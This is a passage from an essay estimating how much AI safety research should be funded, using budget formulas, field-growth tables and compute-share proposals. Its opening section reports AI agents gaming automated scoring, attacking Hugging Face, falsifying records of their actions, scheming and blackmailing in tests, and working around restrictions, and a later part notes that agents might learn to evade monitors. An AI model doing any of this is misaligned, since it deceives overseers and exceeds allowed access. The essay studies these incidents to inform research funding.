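### When the evidence arrived

For most of this history, the evidence for misbehaving AI came from games and thought experiments. It became more realistic only after about 2023.

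| Date | Finding | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A program collects points instead of finishing a race | Video game |
| January 2024 | Safety training fails to remove a hidden behaviour | Researchers had trained the behaviour in |
| December 2024 | Five of six leading models scheme against instructions | Artificial tests |
| June 2025 | Models from several companies resort to blackmail or leaks | Fictional workplaces designed to tempt them |
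| July 2026 | Hundreds of agents attack an outside company | Real computers, during a test |
| October 2026 | Anthropic reports unintended actions by Claude | Evaluations and everyday internal use |

An obvious weakness of the 2024 and 2025 tests was that researchers had designed the situations to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. This is encouraging, but a model might also do better because it recognises a famous test.

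In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had released by summer 2025 would take misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe.

The July 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Many worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scoring, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the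 records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators checked contained some falsification, all of it small in scale.

Nobody had set out to provoke this, which makes it stronger evidence than the earlier tests. The investigation still had limits. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

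METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions that Claude took in evaluations and internal use. Some of these actions affected real websites, including government ones, and in most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

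### Misbehaviour and catastrophe

By late 2026 it was no longer speculative that advanced AI systems sometimes pursue aims their makers did not intend, ignore limits, cooperate with one another and hide what they have done. Companies and outside investigators had seen all of this on real computers, and there was a large amount of evidence for it.

To cause the catastrophe that people fear, in which AI kills a large part of humanity by its own actions, it would have to gain far more power than any system has shown and keep it while people tried to stop it. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and activity on their message board fell sharply within about five days. They showed no sign of wanting to harm people or to take control of anything beyond what might help with the scoring.

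How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what that person expected. Suppose a sceptic thought such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI was on course for catastrophe, and a 45% chance if it wasn't. The incidents should then raise the sceptic's estimate from 1% to about 2%, or from 10% to about 18%. Someone who thought such behaviour almost impossible if AI was safe should change their estimate much more. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

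The bird flu of 2005 is a reasonable comparison for AI in December 2026. Officials knew that the virus could kill people but not whether it would ever spread easily between them. Similarly, harmful behaviour by AI has been documented, but the claim that it could lead to a global disaster still rests on argument. Unlike the virus, AI is becoming more capable every few months because companies are working to improve it.

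## How large should early AI safety research have been, and how large should it be now?

Any budget for AI safety research still rests on guesses, so the estimate below is an illustration. It lists each guess separately so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see the effect on the total.

### A budget from four guesses

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the period the research would protect, and that the loss would be $1,000 trillion, or about ten years of world output. At the world average value of a statistical life, that loss equals about 270 million deaths, or 3% of humanity, which is far short of extinction.

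The third guess is the avoidable share, the fraction of the loss that successful research would prevent. The illustration uses 10%, because companies might ignore a good remedy, or it might address only one of the ways AI could go wrong. Success is then worth 1% × $1,000 trillion × 10%, or $1 trillion.

The last guess is how hard the problem is. With logarithmic returns and the same range of difficulty as in the earlier example, $1 million to $1 trillion, the next dollar after a total of *z* raises the chance of success by 1/(13.8*z*). Here 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million, the ratio between the two ends of the range. Spending should continue until the next dollar brings just one dollar of benefit:

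best total = probability × loss × avoidable share ÷ 13.8

With these numbers, the best total is about $72 billion for an estimated risk of 1% and about $0.7 billion for an estimated risk of 0.01%. The larger sum would give an 81% chance of solving the problem, and the smaller one 48%.

### How fast a field can grow

Nobody could have spent $72 billion well in 2015, when at most a few dozen people worked on AI safety. The amount a field can use well in a year, its absorptive capacity, depends on how many people it has and how quickly they can train others. If a field starts at $10 million a year and doubles its spending every year, it needs about 13 years to spend $72 billion and about 6 years to spend $0.7 billion. A hundredfold disagreement about the risk therefore changes when the field needs to start by less than seven years.

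Doubling every year would be much faster than the field has grown, though. The number of people working on AI safety grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a curve with 21% annual growth to the number of technical researchers since 2010.

| Yearly growth | Years to spend $72 billion | Years to spend $0.7 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
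| 100% | 12.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 23.7 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| 21% | 38.4 | 14.6 | 23.8 |

Slower growth makes both an early start and the disagreement about risk more important. For a danger expected in 2040, a field growing by 40% a year would have had to start in about 2016 to spend $72 billion by then, but could start as late as 2030 to spend $0.7 billion. The sceptic and the worried funder would choose similar start dates only if the field could double every year.

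Some fields have grown much faster than 40% a year because they could hire people who already had the right skills. The field growth analysis compared AI safety with other large technical projects, using numbers from ChatGPT with web search. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while the Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 2,000. It concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few researchers would be much worse than having too many.

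At 40% growth, the AI safety field would pass 3,000 people in about 2028. The $72 billion budget implies a larger field, since it would spend about $20 billion in its final year, enough for 20,000 people at $1 million each, including their computing. A budget that size makes sense only if experiments on large models use much of the money, or if AI systems do much of the work.

### The guesses that matter most

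Changing one guess at a time shows what the total depends on.

| Assumption | Best total |
|---|---|
| Starting guesses | $72 billion |
| Probability of 0.01% | $0.7 billion |
| Probability of 10% | $724 billion |
| Loss of $100 trillion, one year of world output | $7.2 billion |
| Research could avoid 1% of the loss | $7.2 billion |
| Research could avoid 50% of the loss | $362 billion |
| Difficulty between $1 million and $1,000 trillion | $48 billion |
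| Difficulty between $1 billion and $1 trillion | $145 billion |
| An even chance that no amount of research would work | $36 billion |

The range of difficulty has little effect on the best total, since making the hardest case a thousand times as expensive cuts it by only a third. The total is directly proportional to each of the other three guesses. The avoidable share therefore matters as much as the probability, though it gets far less attention. It depends on whether companies and governments would use what researchers discover, which a funder can partly influence.

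Because it assumes logarithmic returns, the formula also justifies some research on very small risks, down to about 1 in 7 million if the other guesses are unchanged. At that level, the result mostly reflects the assumption that $1 million could be enough to solve the problem.

A funder who can't decide whether the risk is 1% or 0.01% can compare how much each mistake would lose. The next table shows how far the net benefit would fall short of what the best budget for the true risk would give.

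| Total budget | Shortfall if the risk is 1% | Shortfall if the risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $262 billion | $0 |
| $7.2 billion | $102 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $72 billion | $0 | $68 billion |

The middle budget avoids more than 90% of the waste that the largest budget would cause if the risk is low, and about 60% of the shortfall that the smallest would leave if the risk is high, although it is not the best choice in either case. Spending $7 billion first and then reviewing the evidence is a sensible way to handle the disagreement, provided there is time to spend more.

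### Asteroids and pandemics as a check

The formula implies that research spending should be 0.72% of the expected loss. This percentage is the avoidable share of the loss divided by 13.8, so it doesn't depend on the probability of the catastrophe. Spending on other dangers gives a rough comparison.

NASA spent $3 million to $5 million a year on its first regular asteroid search. That was 0.14% to 0.24% of the expected loss based on the 2003 estimates of casualties and their value, and at most 0.05% based on the 2017 estimates. Since Covid-19, the world has spent roughly $10 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, about 1.4% of the $712 billion that Glennerster and colleagues estimated as the expected annual loss from pandemics.

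A 1% chance of losing $1,000 trillion, spread over 20 years, is an expected loss of $500 billion a year. The asteroid ratios would then justify spending between about $140 million and $1.2 billion a year, and the pandemic ratio about $7 billion. The illustration's $72 billion comes to $3.6 billion a year, which is between the asteroid and pandemic figures.

That agreement is weak support for the illustration. The asteroid figures are what NASA received, which was less than its advisers thought it needed, and finding large asteroids was unusually cheap. The pandemic figure is mostly spending on preparedness, not research. The illustration's ratio also depends on the guess that research could avoid 10% of the loss. If research could avoid 50%, the ratio would be 3.6%, higher than for either asteroids or pandemics.

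### A fixed share of AI research

Another approach ties safety spending to spending on AI itself, which avoids having to guess the probability of catastrophe. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon.

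A budget set as a share grows automatically as companies put more into AI, and it works when nobody agrees on the risk. But a fixed share makes sense only if the right amount of safety research rises in step with all other AI research, and the paper includes no calculation showing why the share should be a third rather than a tenth. The third would also cover work on bias and on the values of different populations, as well as on catastrophes, so a company could meet the target while doing little about the dangers in the illustration.

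If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research computing from 6% to a third, safety computing would grow more than fivefold, assuming the total stayed the same. However, IT之家 reports that Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training the largest models. The computing share therefore doesn't measure the whole effort, and giving safety a third of the researchers could be a very different commitment from giving it a third of the chips.

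Newer proposals have concentrated on computing because auditors can count it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the computing that a company uses to make AI more capable. They compare two breakdowns of an AI company's computing:

| Use of computing | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
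| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the second column, other research makes up 37% of all research, more than Bengio and colleagues asked for. But it has grown less than threefold, and most of the change in its share comes from cutting capability research. This company could not reach a third just by taking computing from customers. Even if it stopped serving them, other research would get only 23% of its computing, or about 26% of all research. A company that uses more of its computing for customers could reach a third without cutting capability research. In Gan's example, capability research gets 50% of the computing, customers 45% and safety 5%, so moving 20 points from customers to safety would be enough. A rule that sets only the share doesn't specify where the computing comes from, even though the source greatly affects how fast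 AI advances.

Gan examines whether computing for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves AI advancing on the same schedule, while taking it from capability research slows AI down, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main calculation, taking it from capability research always loses less once that research uses more than 64% of a company's computing. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking it from capability research.

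Gan assumes that halving capability research's share of computing slows the research by only about 30%. The fall from 64% to 19% would then leave it running at 54% of its former speed. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up stronger rules.

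Another version, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), takes its benchmark from the nuclear industry. ptd notes that safety often makes up at least 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and proposes the middle of that range as safety's share of compute. That share would be due by the time AI scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, was the strongest public model at the time of a hack that ptd says caused $3 billion to $6 billion in damage. ptd assumes that each five points double the danger, so AI at 205 points could do about 150 times as much damage as the hack, similar to the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster.

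ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. One hack is a poor basis for a scale of danger, and a score that rises with test results may not rise with the ability to do harm. The target is also late, since a forecasting model that ptd cites puts AI better than top human experts at about 210 points. Still, a commitment tied to a published score is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously.

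Every share rule depends on companies labeling their research honestly. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research needs audited reports of how companies use their computing, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In a longer version of the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest reports every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that a company says do not improve capabilities. They think strong auditing could keep errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error would exceed the 4% that their example company gives to other research before the cap.

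### Starting small and growing on agreed signs

A staged budget starts with a small permanent group, costing perhaps $10 million to $20 million a year. Its members study the danger, train newcomers and keep a list of signs that would justify spending more. A field that spends $10 million a year is about seven years ahead of one that spends $1 million, if spending grows 40% a year. Over 20 years the group would cost at most $400 million, which even a funder who puts the risk at 0.01% could justify.

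In the next stage, funding grows when an agreed sign appears, and it grows less if the sign is weaker. In the illustration, the best total is proportional to the probability of the danger. When that probability is small, a sign that is ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't raises the best total almost tenfold. A funder who began with a probability of 0.01% and a limit of $0.7 billion would raise the limit to about $7 billion.

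A trigger needs an exact definition, because the obvious measurements are easy to misread. In August 2026, an Anthropic monitoring system blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions by AI agents, or roughly one in 47,000. The count would rise if agents did more work, and the rate could fall either because models behaved better or because they had learned to avoid the monitor. A useful trigger would specify the kind of action, its severity, and who checks the record.

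Other evidence concerns how much time is left, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of development has doubled. Faster development leaves fewer years to spend the money, though it does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely. A funder should therefore spend sooner, even if the best total stays the same.

Large programmes come last, once researchers have a method that works on a small scale and needs more computing power, engineers or testing sites. Each should run for a fixed term, perhaps five years, and continue only if outside reviewers recommend it. Funders should split the work among several groups at first, since nobody knows which approach will succeed.

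The plan also needs rules for cutting back. Bengio and colleagues propose legal requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. A research budget could work the same way. If a predicted danger fails to appear in systems where most experts expected it, the estimated risk and the spending limit should both fall. If outside reviewers find no useful results from two years of larger budgets, the budget should stop growing. The permanent group would be exempt from these cuts, because rebuilding it would take years.

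Funders also have to plan for a sudden loss of money, because many donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might matter less because funding would be worth much less then. That is reasonable if a crash means that AI has stalled, but if investors had only overpaid, research could continue at the companies while independent work runs out of money. Keeping two years of the permanent group's costs in ordinary bonds would protect against that cheaply.

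### A range for 2015

The formula's best total is a poor guide to the right budget for 2015, because the field was too small to use much money. Employing 30 to 50 people at $200,000 to $300,000 each would have cost $6 million to $15 million a year. A plausible budget for 2015 is $10 million to $50 million. Ten million would have supported the people already working on the problem and a few newcomers. Fifty million would also have paid for university posts and students, but the field could have used that much well only after two or three years of rapid growth.

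Actual spending was at or just below the bottom of that range. Published grants from 2014 to 2019 averaged about $7 million a year, excluding the large grants to OpenAI and the Georgetown policy centre, and one estimate for the whole field in 2017 was $9 million. Companies and universities also paid for research that these figures don't include.

More funding would probably have been worthwhile even at many sceptics' estimates of the risk. Doubling those grants would have cost about $43 million over six years and, assuming logarithmic returns, added 5 percentage points to the chance of success. With the other guesses unchanged, that was worth paying for if the risk was above about 1 in 120,000. If research that early had only a tenth of the value of later work, in line with Ord's guess, the threshold rises to about 1 in 12,000, still slightly below 0.01%. Someone who put the risk at one in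 a million had good reason to oppose the extra funding.

A field that started at $10 million in 2015 and grew by 40% a year would have spent about $1.4 billion by the end of 2026. Donors and governments have committed more, perhaps $3 billion, but they committed over half of it in 2026. By starting slowly, the field therefore lost time and experienced people more than it lost money. Researchers who would have joined in 2016 would now have ten years of experience, which new grants can't replace.

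### A range for late 2026

By late 2026 a funder also knows that about $3 billion has not solved the problem. If it can be solved, the solution must cost between $3 billion and $1 trillion, which changes the 13.8 in the formula to 5.8. The next dollar is therefore more likely to solve the problem than it seemed in 2015, so the best total to spend rises for anyone whose estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

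| Probability of catastrophe | Best total | Still to spend | Years needed, starting at $2 billion a year and growing by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Less than already spent | $0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | $17 billion | $14 billion | about 4 |
| 1% | $172 billion | $169 billion | about 10½ |

Funders who put the risk at 0.1% and those who put it at 1% disagree by a factor of ten about total spending, but both would let the field grow next year as fast as it can use the money. Their budgets would not differ until about 2030. A funder who still puts the risk at 0.01% should stop funding anything beyond the small permanent group. Funding more than that group makes sense only if the risk is above about 0.017%, or 0.03% if companies have spent another $3 billion on the same problem.

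A plausible range for spending on AI safety research in late 2026 is $2 billion to $6 billion a year, not counting what companies spend on their own safety teams. The lower end would keep spending near its present level and give the field time to hire. The upper end would triple spending again, after philanthropic funders roughly tripled theirs between 2025 and 2026. If the field has about 2,100 people in 2027, $2 billion would be almost $1 million per person and $6 billion nearly $3 million. Most of the extra $4 billion would have to go to computing, because the field can't train people that quickly.

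Donors and governments are providing about $1.9 billion in 2026, just under the bottom of the range, and some of that money covers later years. The companies' own spending is unknown. The immediate shortage is of experienced researchers and people to assess grants.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated that $40 billion a year in funding depended on the two listings. Not all of it would go to AI safety. If it did, the field would have to grow 40%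 a year for about nine years before it could use that much in a year, so donors would do better to invest most of the money and pay for training now.

### Would the money be wasted?

If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the research will turn out to be unnecessary. Cotton-Barratt points out that in most such cases the original 1% will later look far too high, and the people who spent 20 years on the problem will look foolish. He thought fear of this embarrassment probably kept people from preparing for an early arrival of AI. Funders face the same fear, and can reduce it by publishing their estimate and reasoning when they make a grant.

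Waste within the research lowers the best total only if the wasted share grows with the budget. Suppose nine dollars in every ten achieve nothing, whatever the budget. The chance of success at $72 billion falls from 81% to 64%, but the best total is still $72 billion, because the next dollar raises the useful total by the same percentage as before. If useful work instead rises with the square root of spending, the wasted share grows and the best total halves to $36 billion. This seems the more realistic worry, since a field that grows too fast hires weaker people and has too few experts to supervise them. It is an argument for steady growth and outside review.

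### Would companies do the work anyway?

Companies will do some safety research because customers want reliable products. If they were certain to spend $50 billion on the right research, outside funders should add only $22 billion to reach the $72 billion total. If companies were going to spend more than $72 billion, outside funders should add nothing. A grant doesn't increase total research if it only lets a company cut its own safety budget.

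But companies have little reason to pay for research that could delay a product or help a competitor. Outsiders should therefore favour such research, including independent tests of dangerous abilities, studies of hidden aims, and investigations after something goes wrong. Companies involved in this work can control some of what the public learns, as OpenAI could with the report on the Hugging Face attack.

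Public funders could also make their money conditional on a company keeping up its own spending. A fixed spending share has the same effect, since a company that receives outside help still has to meet it.

### Would it speed up AI?

This is the most serious of the three objections, because money that speeds up AI could do harm. Preference training may have done so by making chatbots good enough to sell.

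In the illustration, a $72 billion programme with an 81% chance of avoiding 10% of the loss removes about 8% of the expected loss. If the same research made the catastrophe 9% more likely, by speeding up AI or making people too confident, it would do more harm than good even if it were free. If success could avoid half the loss, the research would have to raise the risk by about 68% to cancel its benefit. A funder who doubts that anyone will use the results should therefore be especially careful about side effects.

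Larsen and Dean suggest one remedy, which is to classify a safety project as capability research if it also improves AI. This rule would probably have excluded preference training from safety research in 2017. It might also exclude useful work now, such as getting models to follow instructions reliably, which makes them both safer and more valuable. Charitable funders can accept that loss, because companies have strong reason to pay for such work themselves.

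Tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, computer security and accident investigations are less likely to speed up AI, though all of them could. Developers can use a test as a training target, and a better monitor may make a company more willing to release a dangerous model. Funders can ask applicants to predict these effects, then pay someone else to check a few years later whether they happened.
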